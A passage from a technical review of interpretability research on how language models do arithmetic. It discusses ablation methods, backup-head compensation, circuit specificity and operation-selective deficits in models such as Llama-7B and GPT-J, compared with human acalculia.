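These methods score heads, MLP blocks or neurons one at a time, but a model may spread a piece of information over many of them. Distributed alignment search looks for directions in the activation instead. The researcher chooses a variable, such as the carry, and collects pairs of prompts in which it differs. The search rotates the activation's coordinates and copies the first $k$ of them from one prompt to the other, as described in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods. It adjusts the rotation, but not the model's weights, until the model gives the answer that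 the swapped variable implies. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) applies the method to comparison as well.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the carry in four-digit addition. The researchers matched pairs of prompts so that swapping the carry should change only one digit of the answer. They trained the search on 1,024 pairs and kept 64 others for the final test. In both versions of the model they studied, the search found a region that took up about half of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions. Copying such a large region between prompts does little harm when they are so alike, but deleting half the residual stream would probably destroy far more than the carry.

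A trained search can also succeed for the wrong reason. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, discuss earlier work in which copying a subspace changed a model's behaviour through a pathway that was inactive on normal inputs. Success on new prompts makes accidental fitting less likely, but the intervention may still work through such a pathway.

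### Switching them off

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares several ways to replace an activation. The main ones are below, along with projection, which removes chosen directions instead of a whole component.

| Method | Replacement | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | Zero may be far from any normal value |
| Mean ablation | The average over many prompts | The average may match no real prompt |
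| Resample ablation | The value from another, randomly chosen prompt | It brings in the other prompt's information |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that does least harm to the model's performance | Finding the constant takes extra computation |
| Projection | The activation minus its part in the chosen directions | Those directions go to zero, which may not be a normal value |

Mean ablation can also fail when prompts differ in length. Researchers usually average activations separately at each token position, and only the longest prompt may reach the last position. The average there is then that prompt's own activation, so the ablation removes nothing at that position. An arithmetic test can avoid this by using numbers that are all the same length in tokens.

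To project a subspace out of an activation $h$, the researcher puts the directions to be removed into the columns of a matrix $Q$, with each column of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The new activation is

$$h' = h - QQ^\top h$$

Removing the direction (1, 0) from $h$ = (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). Everything at right angles to the removed directions stays the same. However, removal can give later layers a state that no prompt would produce. For example, if a model stores the ten possible last digits as points around a circle centred on zero, removing the plane of that circle moves every number to the centre, which represents no digit.

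Even copying real values can produce abnormal activations. In a geometric example from Grant and colleagues, normal activations fill a disc of radius 1, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. They found that three common intervention methods shift activations away from normal ones. A shift is harmless if later layers ignore the directions in which it occurs, but it can also trigger computations that never happen on normal prompts.

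Zeroing can even strengthen the signal it is supposed to delete. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place every replacement value on a scale defined by two matched prompts. If a neuron has activation $a$ on the current prompt and $a'$ on its partner, the dose of a replacement value $v$ is

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a' - a$$

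A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two prompts, and −1 sets it to its value on the partner prompt. Suppose a neuron has activation 6 on additions and 4 on subtractions. Zeroing it during an addition gives a dose of −5, far past the −1 that matches subtraction. Zeroing it during a subtraction gives a dose of +5, which exaggerates the subtraction signal. The ablation could therefore damage addition and spare subtraction, even though both operations use the neuron.

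Ahmad and colleagues studied neurons that separate true statements from false ones in four language models. They found that zero and mean ablation gave a different dose for each pair of prompts, sometimes outside the normal range. Averaging over a balanced set of prompts gave a neutral dose overall, but not for each pair.

Some of the damage from an ablation may be unrelated to what the component was computing. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this in image classifiers by replacing a block's output with its mean, then applying a disturbance of the same size in the same place but with its coordinates shuffled. In the smallest MambaVision model, the shuffled version did almost exactly the same damage on average. In another classifier, DeiT-Small, the real ablation did up to 4.2 points more damage than the shuffled one,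 so the content of some blocks mattered there. The same control would work in a language model.

The choice between zero and mean ablation sometimes matters little. When Li and Subramani repeated their main experiments with mean ablation, the drops in accuracy for circuits of heads and MLP blocks correlated at 0.97 with those from zero ablation.

### How other components compensate

GPT-2 small has three attention heads that do most to produce the correct name in the indirect object identification (IOI) task. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that removing all three reduces the correct name's lead of 2.57 logits by only 0.28, because eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

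Methods that score components in the intact model tend to miss these backups. Gong and colleagues instead measure how much a component's importance grows after the main heads are removed. On a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1, their method scored 0.94 at distinguishing the known backups from other heads. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67.

How much a model compensates depends on its size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied IOI in Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data in the same order. They calculated how far removing the heads should reduce the correct name's lead if the rest of the model did not respond, and compared this with the actual fall. When the expected fall was 0.5 logits, the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, compensated for about 0.55, so the lead grew slightly.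 In the largest, with 12 billion, the lead still fell by about 0.38 logits.

Gupta and colleagues traced the compensation to two main sources. Some heads normally lower the score of the name the model is about to predict, and they lower it less when the signal for that name weakens. Other heads and MLP blocks raise the correct name's score more than usual. The smaller models had more of this suppression to reduce, and in the larger models the remaining attention heads also compensated for less of the loss.

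There is some disagreement about what backups do before the damage. Gong and colleagues describe them as dormant. Ahmad and colleagues argue that many apparent backups are counterweights, which already oppose a signal in the intact model and push back less when the signal shrinks. They fitted each downstream unit's contribution $E$ with a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

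Of the 81 units tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and in 52 of those $\gamma$ was negative, as it should be for a counterweight. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the responses to other doses fairly well. This is good evidence against emergency switching in the 68 units, because a unit that switched on only in an emergency would stay flat until the signal fell below some level. However, the main experiments covered only true-or-false judgements.

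An ability that survives an ablation, like division in Llama-7B, may therefore just have a better backup than an ability that fails. Researchers can check for this by fixing the outputs of later heads at their values from the intact run, so that those heads cannot respond to the damage. When Gong and colleagues did this to the backup heads they had identified, the correct name's lead fell sharply. None of these studies measured compensation in arithmetic, where it could be stronger or weaker.

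### Controls for a selective deficit

Removing almost any part of a model does some harm. Matched random ablation controls for this by removing the same number and type of components, chosen at random. Li and Subramani chose them from outside the circuit and defined its necessity as

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy after random ablation} - \text{accuracy after circuit ablation}}{\text{intact accuracy}}$$

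A random set may still be a weak control if removing it hardly affects the model. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the real set in depth, damage to the task and overall change in output. Removing these did not reveal the backup heads, so the finding depended on which heads were removed and not just on how much their removal disrupted the model.

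The control task also needs its own random comparison. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, looked for features that respond specifically to ungrammatical sentences, and set three conditions for a selective effect. Applied to arithmetic, they would be:

- Removing the chosen components changes addition more than removing random ones does.
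- It changes the control task no more than random ablation does, and only slightly.
- The difference between the two tasks is larger than it is after random ablation.

Hardy and Padó tested 13 grammatical phenomena in six models. The target effect, the first of the three conditions, appeared for most phenomena in most models, so a study that checked only for it would have reported widespread success. All three conditions were met together with statistical significance for only one phenomenon, in GPT-2. In most other cases, the features that affected ungrammatical sentences also affected grammatical ones.

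Researchers should also choose components on one set of problems and measure the damage on another. Munigety found that an important IOI head had almost the same effect on reworded prompts. Features for particular names often still activated on new prompts, but they influenced the answer much less. For arithmetic, the new problems should include unfamiliar pairs of numbers and other formats, such as "What is 47 plus 25?"

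Graded damage can test whether two tasks depend on a single capacity. A researcher can remove 5%, 10% and 20% of a circuit, or reduce its output in steps, and plot addition accuracy against comparison accuracy. If both tasks depend only on how much of one shared capacity remains, damage to any component must move the model along the same curve. If damage to two components produces clearly different curves, the tasks do not depend on one shared capacity alone, even if the model can still partly do both.

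### How specific the circuits are

Li and Subramani's specificity gap measures whether a task depends on its own circuit more than on those of other tasks. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the accuracy that task A loses when the researcher ablates task B's circuit, and let $n$ be the number of tasks. Then

$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

If removing the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 70 points, and removing another task's circuit lowers it by 30 points on average, the gap is 40 points.

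A large gap does not by itself establish a dissociation. If ablating the addition circuit destroyed performance on every task, while ablating the other circuits barely affected addition, addition would have a large gap even though its circuit was not specific to it. Researchers therefore also need to report $\Delta_B^A$, the damage that ablating the addition circuit does to each other task.

Li and Subramani tested two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, IOI, a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard versions of ARC, a school science test. They used Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3-4B. For each task, they used 1,000 prompts to find the circuit and 200 others to measure the damage.

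They used two variants of attribution patching to find the components. The first, which uses integrated gradients, averages the sensitivity over five points between the clean and corrupted prompts, because a single measurement can be near zero even when the component matters. The second, relevance patching, calculates the sensitivity with modified rules for the backward pass. In the main experiments, they kept the units that scored in the top 10% for at least half the prompts.

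The table shows results for circuits of whole heads and MLP blocks, and for circuits of single neurons. Reuse is the share of a single prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit.

| | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, relevance patching | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
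| Neurons, integrated gradients | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were therefore stable from prompt to prompt but hardly specific to a task. Their size helps explain this. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, and with integrated gradients the circuit for a typical addition prompt contained about 24 of them. Removing nearly every MLP block would destroy most abilities. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks shared 14 MLP blocks and three heads. One of these heads attended strongly to digits in addition problems and to names in IOI, so it seems to pick out relevant tokens whatever the task.

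The circuit also depended heavily on the method used to find it. Circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 when they were found by different methods, where 1 means identical. Circuits for different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56, when both were found with integrated gradients. Researchers who claim that a model has "an addition circuit" should therefore say how they found it.

Neuron circuits were much more specific, but few neurons recurred across prompts. In arithmetic, this may be partly because neurons respond to particular numbers, like the one in Llama-7B that favours "8" and its translations. A circuit found with sums below 50 could then miss neurons used for larger sums, and the effect of ablating it might look like the loss of a number range. Removing more neurons doesn't solve the problem. When Li and Subramani raised the share of units selected for each prompt from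 10% to 30%, the mean gap for integrated gradients fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points.

Features from a sparse autoencoder may be a useful compromise for addition. In Gemma 2 2B, the only model in which Li and Subramani tested them, reuse for addition rose from 4% with neurons to 41% with features. Feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and had roughly a tenth as many units. But the researchers left untouched the part of the model's activations that the autoencoder failed to reproduce, so some information about numbers could survive there.

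Addition was also the only task for which heads and MLP blocks showed clear specificity. Li and Subramani compared circuits in pairs, using only components that appeared for every prompt, and removed those in one task's circuit but not the other's. Removing addition's components this way eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and an average of 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks. Whole components can therefore still be useful if researchers first exclude those shared with other tasks.

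None of the other five tasks involved arithmetic, however. The two ARC tests, which resemble each other closely, were the only pair whose neuron circuits overlapped substantially. The circuits for addition and subtraction might overlap in the same way, so a circuit that looks specific to addition when compared with science questions could serve both operations.

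## Ablations that impair one operation more than another

To find out whether a model's operations are separable, researchers have to ablate a component and then test all four arithmetic operations. Yu and Ananiadou did this for every attention head in Llama-7B. Their result is an early one on an old model, which Meta released in 2023 and which gets almost half of its two-digit multiplications and divisions wrong even before ablation. However, they published enough detail to show what a selective deficit in a model looks like and where the evidence for it is weak.

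### Addition and division in Llama-7B

Yu and Ananiadou wrote 1,600 prompts with two-digit numbers. They used four phrasings for each operation, such as "15 + 37 =" and "The sum of 15 and 37 is", and spelled out some of the numbers. They ran the set 1,024 times, zeroing a different head each time. Zeroing a head lowered average accuracy by at most 2% for 976 of the heads, and by 10% or more for only three.

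The table covers the five heads with the largest effects. Head 17.22 is head 22 in layer 17. Each cell gives the drop in accuracy in percentage points and then, in brackets, as a share of the intact model's accuracy.

| Ablated head | Addition (intact 96.8%) | Subtraction (intact 94.4%) | Multiplication (intact 56.6%) | Division (intact 51.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.22 | 53.9 (56%) | 22.1 (23%) | 6.1 (11%) | 3.2 (6%) |
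| 14.19 | 4.3 (4%) | 1.2 (1%) | 5.3 (9%) | 37.6 (73%) |
| 15.9 | 13.6 (14%) | 9.8 (10%) | 5.7 (10%) | 21.9 (43%) |
| 15.23 | 7.1 (7%) | 7.9 (8%) | 4.3 (8%) | 7.6 (15%) |
| 16.1 | 5.2 (5%) | 15.3 (16%) | none | 4.3 (8%) |

Heads 17.22 and 14.19 are the pair that doubly dissociates addition from division, since ablating one impairs addition more and ablating the other impairs division more. The pattern holds whether the loss is measured in percentage points or as a share of the intact model's accuracy, so division's low starting score cannot explain it. If each head counts as a circuit and only these two operations are compared, Li and Subramani's specificity gap is 50 points for addition and 34 for division.

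A second weakness is that Yu and Ananiadou chose these heads by their scores on the same prompts, and picking the largest of 1,024 losses exaggerates them. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each operation had 400 prompts and that zeroing a harmless head randomly switched 10% of the answers between right and wrong. The standard error of the change in accuracy would be about 1.6 points, and the largest apparent loss among 1,024 such heads would be about 5 points. The losses of 54 and 38 points are far too large to arise this way, but the losses of 4 to 6 points in multiplication could.

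Yu and Ananiadou repeated the search with numbers of other lengths, using only prompts written in symbols, and ablating the same two heads again did the most damage. Without head 17.22, the model lost 47% of its accuracy on one-digit additions, 58% on two-digit ones and 53% on three-digit ones. Without head 14.19, the losses in division were 55%, 72% and 53%. This is good evidence that the choice of heads was not a fluke. However, they zeroed the heads in every case and acknowledge that other ways of replacing activations might give different results.

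### Subtraction and multiplication

Ablating head 17.22 impairs both addition and subtraction, but subtraction falls by less than half as much. This gap depends on the phrasing and is small on prompts written in symbols, where two-digit subtraction lost 53% of its accuracy and addition lost 58%.

Ablating head 16.1 impaired subtraction more selectively than ablating head 17.22. Accuracy on two-digit subtraction problems written in symbols fell from 80.0% to 33.9%, slightly further than with the other ablation, while accuracy on addition stayed at 89% or higher. On these prompts, ablating a head never removed most of the model's ability to add while sparing subtraction. Subtraction may therefore need whatever head 17.22 supplies and something else as well.

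Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues (2025) tested eight models in *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* and found them much worse at subtraction than at addition. When the answer was negative, the models often gave the right number without the minus sign, even though their activations indicated that the answer should be negative. If a test includes negative answers, an ablation that affects only whether the model writes the sign could therefore look like a loss of subtraction.

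Yu and Ananiadou also tested GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters. The table shows its percentage accuracy after four of the ablations.

| | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 97.0 | 78.6 | 71.0 | 51.5 |
| Without head 13.9 | 94.0 | 41.8 | 72.0 | 50.0 |
| Without head 15.6 | 95.0 | 74.5 | 59.0 | 46.7 |
| Without head 0.11 | 98.0 | 63.6 | 53.0 | 45.6 |
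| Without head 14.14 | 97.0 | 80.0 | 72.0 | 34.4 |

Removing head 13.9 nearly halves accuracy on subtraction and hardly affects anything else. The difficulty of subtraction cannot explain this, because the intact model was less accurate on multiplication and division. As in Llama-7B, ablation can impair subtraction while largely sparing addition. Removing any one of the five most important heads in GPT-J lowered accuracy on addition by at most 3 points.

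Multiplication has no comparable head in Llama-7B. The most harmful ablation for one-digit multiplication lowered accuracy only from 93.0% to 85.4%. For two-digit multiplication, ablating a different head did the most harm, lowering accuracy only from 56.9% to 49.3%. Multiplication may depend on many heads that each contribute a little, or backup heads may make up for the loss of any one. Zeroing heads one at a time cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

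Single heads may matter less in newer models. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) studies sign errors in harder problems, such as determinants, in models including Phi, Gemma and Qwen. One head in Phi seemed to push towards the wrong sign more strongly than any MLP layer, judging by its direct contribution to the output, but ablating it changed almost nothing. This does not contradict the Llama-7B results, because determinants are very different from two-digit sums, but it is a reason not to generalise from those results.

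### Do the heads store arithmetic facts?

Yu and Ananiadou infer that heads 17.22 and 14.19 store memorised one-digit facts, such as 5+2=7. They reason that longer problems consist of one-digit steps, so losing those facts should do similar damage at every length. In addition, the ablation reduced accuracy by 57% on answer digits that require carrying and by 59% on those that don't. These similar drops suggest that the ablated head doesn't help only with carrying.

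This comparison makes a pure carrying deficit unlikely, but it does not show that the head stores facts. The same losses would occur if the head only delivered the numbers or the sign to the final position. A model that never receives the digits 5 and 2 will fail at 5+2 whether the sum appears alone or within 15+32. The losses in subtraction were also less even, at 66% with borrowing and 50% without.

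Their results suggest that the facts could be in the MLP neurons instead. For each one-digit addition and subtraction problem, they identified the 99 most important deep neurons. Zeroing these eliminated the model's accuracy, while zeroing all the other neurons in layers 17 to 31 lowered it by only 3.9%. Division was less concentrated: zeroing the most important neurons lowered accuracy by 84.6%, and zeroing the others lowered it by 48.7%. The heads may supply the input that activates the right neurons, which would explain why those neurons weaken when a head is missing.

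Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, designed a test to distinguish components that carry a problem's operands (the numbers in it) from those that carry its result. They used activation patching, which copies a component's activations from one prompt to another, instead of ablation. The two prompts always had different operands. In one version their results also differed, and in the other the results were the same, as in 25+7 and 14+18. Patching a component that carries operands should affect the output in both versions, but patching one that carries the result should affect it only when the results differ.

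In GPT-J, the attention layers had similar effects whether the results differed or were the same, as expected if they carry the operands. The later MLPs at the final position behaved as if they carry the result, accounting for 40.2% of the total MLP effect when the results differed and only 4.4% when they were the same. In Llama-7B, the figures were 36.1% and 7.5%. This supports the view that attention delivers the operands and MLPs produce the result, although Stolfo and colleagues patched whole attention layers and could have missed a single head that does something else.

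Later studies of individual heads mostly agree. According to *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), 20 of GPT-J's 448 heads produce 84% of the attention effect in addition. Eleven of them carry operands, five take the sum from earlier MLPs and pass it to the output, and four carry a mixture of operands and sums. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) breaks the attention in Llama-3.1-8B into simpler units and finds that the arithmetic ones fetch particular operands. Each unit responds to several unrelated patterns in the numbers, so even these units do not seem to perform a single simple function.

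### Operand heads and operator heads

An attention head that passes on the numbers should serve every operation, so it could not explain why one ablation impairs addition and another impairs division. A head that passes on the operator sign might affect some operations more than others. In *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) looked for both kinds of head in LLaMA2-7B, the successor to Llama-7B.

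They paired ordinary problems with prompts that called for no calculation, such as "42 plus 34 is equal to" with "42 nothing 34 is equal to". They then copied one head's activation from the altered prompt and held all other heads at their original values. This lowered the score of the correct answer by more than 5% for fewer than 5% of heads. Of these, heads 12.22 and 13.11 attended mainly to the operands, while heads 11.8 and 14.2 attended mainly to signs and words such as "plus" and "over".

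The important heads were almost the same for addition and subtraction, which is consistent with the result for head 17.22, and there were more of them for multiplication and division. But each prompt pair compares a prompt that requires calculation with one that doesn't, so this method could easily miss heads that distinguish addition from subtraction.

When Zhang and colleagues replaced the most important heads with their averages, accuracy on their own problems fell by about 70%. Removing randomly chosen heads changed it by no more than about 2%. They also tested the effect on other tasks:

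- On SVAMP, a set of short word problems, accuracy fell from 34.7% to 11.8%.
- On the humanities section of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, it fell only from 42.9% to 42.6%. The model was only about 18 points above chance to begin with, so a loss of language ability had limited room to show.
- On GSM8K, a harder set of word problems, a new search found ten important heads, six of which were already on the list. Removing the other four lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 26% but on plain calculation by only 2%. These four attended mainly to text, such as "GB" in a problem about computer storage.

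The GSM8K result resembles secondary acalculia, since the model can still calculate.

Stolfo and colleagues also compared arithmetic with other tasks. One was retrieving a number from the prompt, as in "Paul has 4 apples and 7 pens. How many pens does Paul have?" The later MLPs accounted for only 8.7% of the MLP effect on this task, and for 4.2% on questions about facts such as capital cities. The researchers then ranked the 4,096 output dimensions of the MLP in layer 19 by their importance to each task. Of the 400 most important for arithmetic, 22% to 23% were also among the 400 most important for retrieving a number. The overlap between arithmetic and factual questions was 9% to 10%, which is what chance would produce. However, patching can show only which components a task normally uses, so these results don't establish that the model could still do the other tasks without the components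 it uses for arithmetic.

None of these experiments removed the operator heads alone. If that ablation kept a model from receiving the division sign, the model might add or subtract instead, answering 80 or 64 to 72/8, just as the patient BRI often gave the sum of two numbers when asked for their product. Yu and Ananiadou report accuracies but not wrong answers, so it is unclear whether Llama-7B without head 14.19 has lost the ability to divide or only the information that it should divide.

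### Processing that several operations share

Later work shows that several operations share much of the computation that leads from problem to answer. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) removed most of Llama-3-8B's normal activity. Through nearly half of the layers, they replaced the state at each token with an average over prompts that had the same token there but different numbers elsewhere. This prevented any token from using information about the other numbers. The final position could then read from the other tokens in only two layers, and the rest of the calculation had to happen at that position alone.

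They found this reduced network using sums of three numbers, then tested it on all four operations with two numbers. The table shows the percentage of the full model's solved problems that the reduced network also solved. The last row gives the largest answer the test allowed, given that no number in a problem was above 100.

| | Subtraction | Division | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
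| Llama-3-8B | 98.7 | 88.7 | 85.4 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.9 | 77.9 | 77.1 | 50.3 |
| Largest allowed answer | 100 | 100 | 200 | 999 |

The same reduced route therefore works for all four operations, though least well for multiplication. Multiplication was not the hardest operation for either model before the ablation; Llama-3.1-8B, for example, solved 73.7% of multiplications and 51.8% of subtractions. But the losses also roughly follow the size of the answers, and Mamidanna and colleagues did not match the answers across operations, whereas Cohen and colleagues did for ATH. The averages also came from prompts with the same operation, so information about the operation sign survived throughout.

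Several studies have tested whether arithmetic operations share a code by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a model's activations. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* reports that one probe trained on all four operations could read the answers from Llama-3 models. In *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), a probe trained to read the hundreds digit of sums was over 80% accurate on products but only 60% to 70% accurate on differences (chance is 10%). By this measure, addition has more in common with multiplication than with subtraction.

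Addition and subtraction look more separate at the level of neurons. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) ranked the MLP neurons of Llama 3 8B by how well their activity distinguished the digits being added or subtracted. The top 100 neurons for the two operations overlapped by 19% for the units digit, 9% for the tens and 20% for the hundreds. They conclude that the circuits are largely distinct. However, these overlaps are well above the 0.7% or so expected from two random sets of 100, given that each layer has 14,336 neurons. A fairer comparison would be the overlap between two addition lists drawn from different problems, since neuron circuits can vary greatly even within one task.

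In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (October 2026) provide the most direct evidence for a shared stage. They studied addition and subtraction in Google's Gemma4-12B, with answers from 0 to 99, and used distributed alignment search to find 22 directions in the residual stream, late in the model, that control the answer. Copying the activation in these directions from one written problem to another made the model give the first problem's answer in 83% of additions and 86% of subtractions.

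They then used the directions found for one operation to swap answers in the other, and measured

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{success with the other operation's directions} - \text{success with random directions}}{\text{success with its own directions} - \text{success with random directions}}$$

Recovery averaged 77%, so the model writes the results of addition and subtraction in largely compatible ways. Nine of the 22 directions determine the digit the model is about to write. When the researchers excluded the directions that the output layer uses to choose a digit, the swap almost never worked. The remaining 13 directions store the rest of the number until the model writes it. Swapping 52 for 57 in those 13 left the first digit unchanged and changed the second digit to match in 78% of cases. Results were similar in a second model, Ministral-3-14B.

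Damage to this late stage should impair addition and subtraction together, perhaps with a small difference because recovery was incomplete. It should also impair tasks without any calculation, since Juan and colleagues found the same arrangement of numbers in the 13 directions when the model only had to repeat a number. If an ablation removed just those 13 directions, the model might write the first digit correctly and then fail on the second. These effects are predictions, because the experiments swapped numbers and did not test how well the model calculates with this stage deleted.

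A selective loss of one operation is therefore more likely to come from damage earlier in the network. This fits the fact that the selective heads in Llama-7B are around the middle of its 32 layers, whereas the shared state in Gemma4-12B is in layer 43 of 48. Multiplication may be an exception. Juan and colleagues left it out of their main experiments because control over its answers was weaker and more widely distributed. The directions they found for it also formed a separate group from those for addition and subtraction.

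### Do models and patients lose the same operations together?

The main contrast in patients is between multiplication, which ATH and BOO had largely lost, and subtraction, which MAR had lost. GPT-J shows a similar contrast. Removing head 13.9 reduces its accuracy on subtraction by 47% and does not reduce its accuracy on multiplication, as in MAR. Removing head 15.6 reduces accuracy by 17% on multiplication and 5% on subtraction, as in ATH and BOO, though the deficit is much milder. In Llama-7B, only the pattern seen in MAR is possible, because removing any one component leaves multiplication largely intact.

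Other combinations fit the triple-code model poorly. Cohen and colleagues predicted that no patient should lose both multiplication and subtraction while keeping addition, but GPT-J without head 0.11 shows this pattern to a moderate degree. Addition may have survived because it was by far the easiest operation for GPT-J. Division failed together with multiplication in ATH and BRI, but both models can lose much of their division while multiplication hardly changes. People may divide by searching a multiplication table, but the models probably do not.

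There was little reason to expect language models to show the same groupings of operations as humans. The triple-code model attributes the human pattern to the different ways children learn each operation, whereas language models learn every operation by predicting text. The grouping of addition with subtraction in Llama-7B, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma4-12B may instead have a mathematical basis, since subtracting a number is the same as adding its negative. McCloskey's theory of separate processes and one shared representation is closer to the combination of selective heads and a shared result, but no single model has yet been shown to have both.

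## Ablations that affect certain number ranges or digits

In the models studied so far, attention heads move the numbers and the operator to the final position, and the MLP neurons there seem to produce the answer. Many of these neurons respond only to certain numbers. Removing some of them could therefore damage some answers and leave others intact, even within one operation.

### Neurons tuned to number patterns

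In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied such neurons in four models, mainly Llama 3 8B. They plotted each neuron's activation against the two numbers in a problem, which ranged from 0 to 300. One neuron in layer 24 is highly active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and its output vector raises the scores of the tokens for those results. For "226-68=", it therefore raises the score of the correct answer, 158, along with the scores of about 30 wrong ones.

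Other neurons can narrow the choice. Suppose a second neuron supports results that end in 8, and a third supports results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Between 150 and 180, the numbers 158, 168 and 178 end in 8, but only 158 also leaves a remainder of 2, so it gets the most support. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the model adds up many rough clues instead of following one procedure. They defined five types of pattern.

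| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Range | Sums between 240 and 270 |
| Remainder | Differences that are divisible by 8 |
| Digits | Sums with a 6 in the tens place |
| Equal numbers | Subtracting a number from itself |
| Several unrelated results | Quotients of 4, 5 or 7 |

The first three types can also apply to one of the numbers in the problem. For example, Baeumel and colleagues show a neuron in layer 15 of the same model that responds when the second number ends in 2. Neurons like this often don't directly make any sensible answer more likely, but seem to provide information that later layers use.

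To find the important neurons, Nikankin and colleagues patched each neuron with its activation from a problem that had a different answer. They did this separately for each operation and ranked the neurons by their average effect. They then kept the top 200 in each layer from the middle of the model onwards, about 1.5% of the total, and replaced the others in those layers with their average activations. The model kept most of its performance. However, they measured performance by dividing the correct answer's logit by the highest logit, and this ratio stays high even if a wrong answer has a slightly higher logit.

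To classify a neuron, they listed all the problems that fit a pattern and an equal number of problems for which the neuron was most active. For patterns in the result, they also considered how strongly the neuron's output supported the correct answer. If at least 60% of the problems were on both lists, they labeled the neuron with that pattern. A neuron could have several labels, and 91% of the important neurons had at least one.

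The 60% threshold is easier to reach by chance for broad patterns than for narrow ones. Only about 9% of the possible subtractions have a result between 150 and 180, so a neuron that responded at random would match about 9% of the list of those problems. Half of all problems have an even first number, so the same neuron would match about 50% of that list. The labels for narrow ranges are therefore more trustworthy than those for odd and even numbers.

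The search method also affects whether neurons seem to respond most to a particular range. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, looked for neurons that respond to the size of a number in 17 models. When they ranked neurons by how closely their activity followed a straight line, they found only neurons whose activity rose or fell steadily as the number grew. When they also allowed for curves, they found that every model had neurons whose activity peaked at an intermediate number, although these were rare or absent among the 30 best neurons in Alibaba's Qwen models.

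### How many neurons belong to one operation

Nikankin and colleagues report that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it. This figure seems to come from comparing the operations in pairs. If the lists for two operations are combined, an average of 54% of the neurons in the combined list appear on both. Each list has 3,200 neurons, so if $s$ is the number they share,

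$$\frac{s}{6400 - s} = 0.54, \qquad s \approx 2240$$

Two operations therefore share about 70% of their important neurons, and at most about 30% can be unique to one operation. Removing all the important neurons for addition would probably damage subtraction too.

This is much more than the 9% to 20% overlap that Baeumel and colleagues found between addition and subtraction, but they ranked neurons by sensitivity to digits, not by effect on the answer. Their figures are also averages across layers that differed widely. For the hundreds digit, the overlap was 45% in layer 20 and zero in layer 24. Together, the two studies suggest that addition and subtraction use many of the same neurons, but that the neurons most sensitive to particular digits differ between the two operations.

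### Removing the neurons for one pattern

If a pattern's neurons do what their label suggests, removing them should mainly harm problems that fit the pattern. Nikankin and colleagues tested this in Llama 3 8B. For each pattern, they chose 100 problems that fit it and 100 that did not, zeroed every neuron labeled with that pattern, and tested the model on both sets. Average accuracy on the matching problems fell by 29 points from 95%. For most patterns, accuracy on the other problems fell less.

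These ablations are tested by comparing problems that match a pattern with problems that don't, with the same neurons removed in both cases. A general weakening of the model is therefore a poor explanation for a larger deficit on the matching problems, unless those problems were already harder. That is possible for a pattern such as sums between 240 and 270, because larger sums may be easier to disrupt. It is unlikely for patterns based on remainders, which include both small and large numbers.

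The model still solved about two thirds of the matching problems. According to Nikankin and colleagues, this is because some neurons respond to only some of the problems that fit their label, and because neurons with other labels also support each answer. For example, without the neurons for 150 to 180, the model could still answer 158 because other neurons support numbers with its last digit and remainders.

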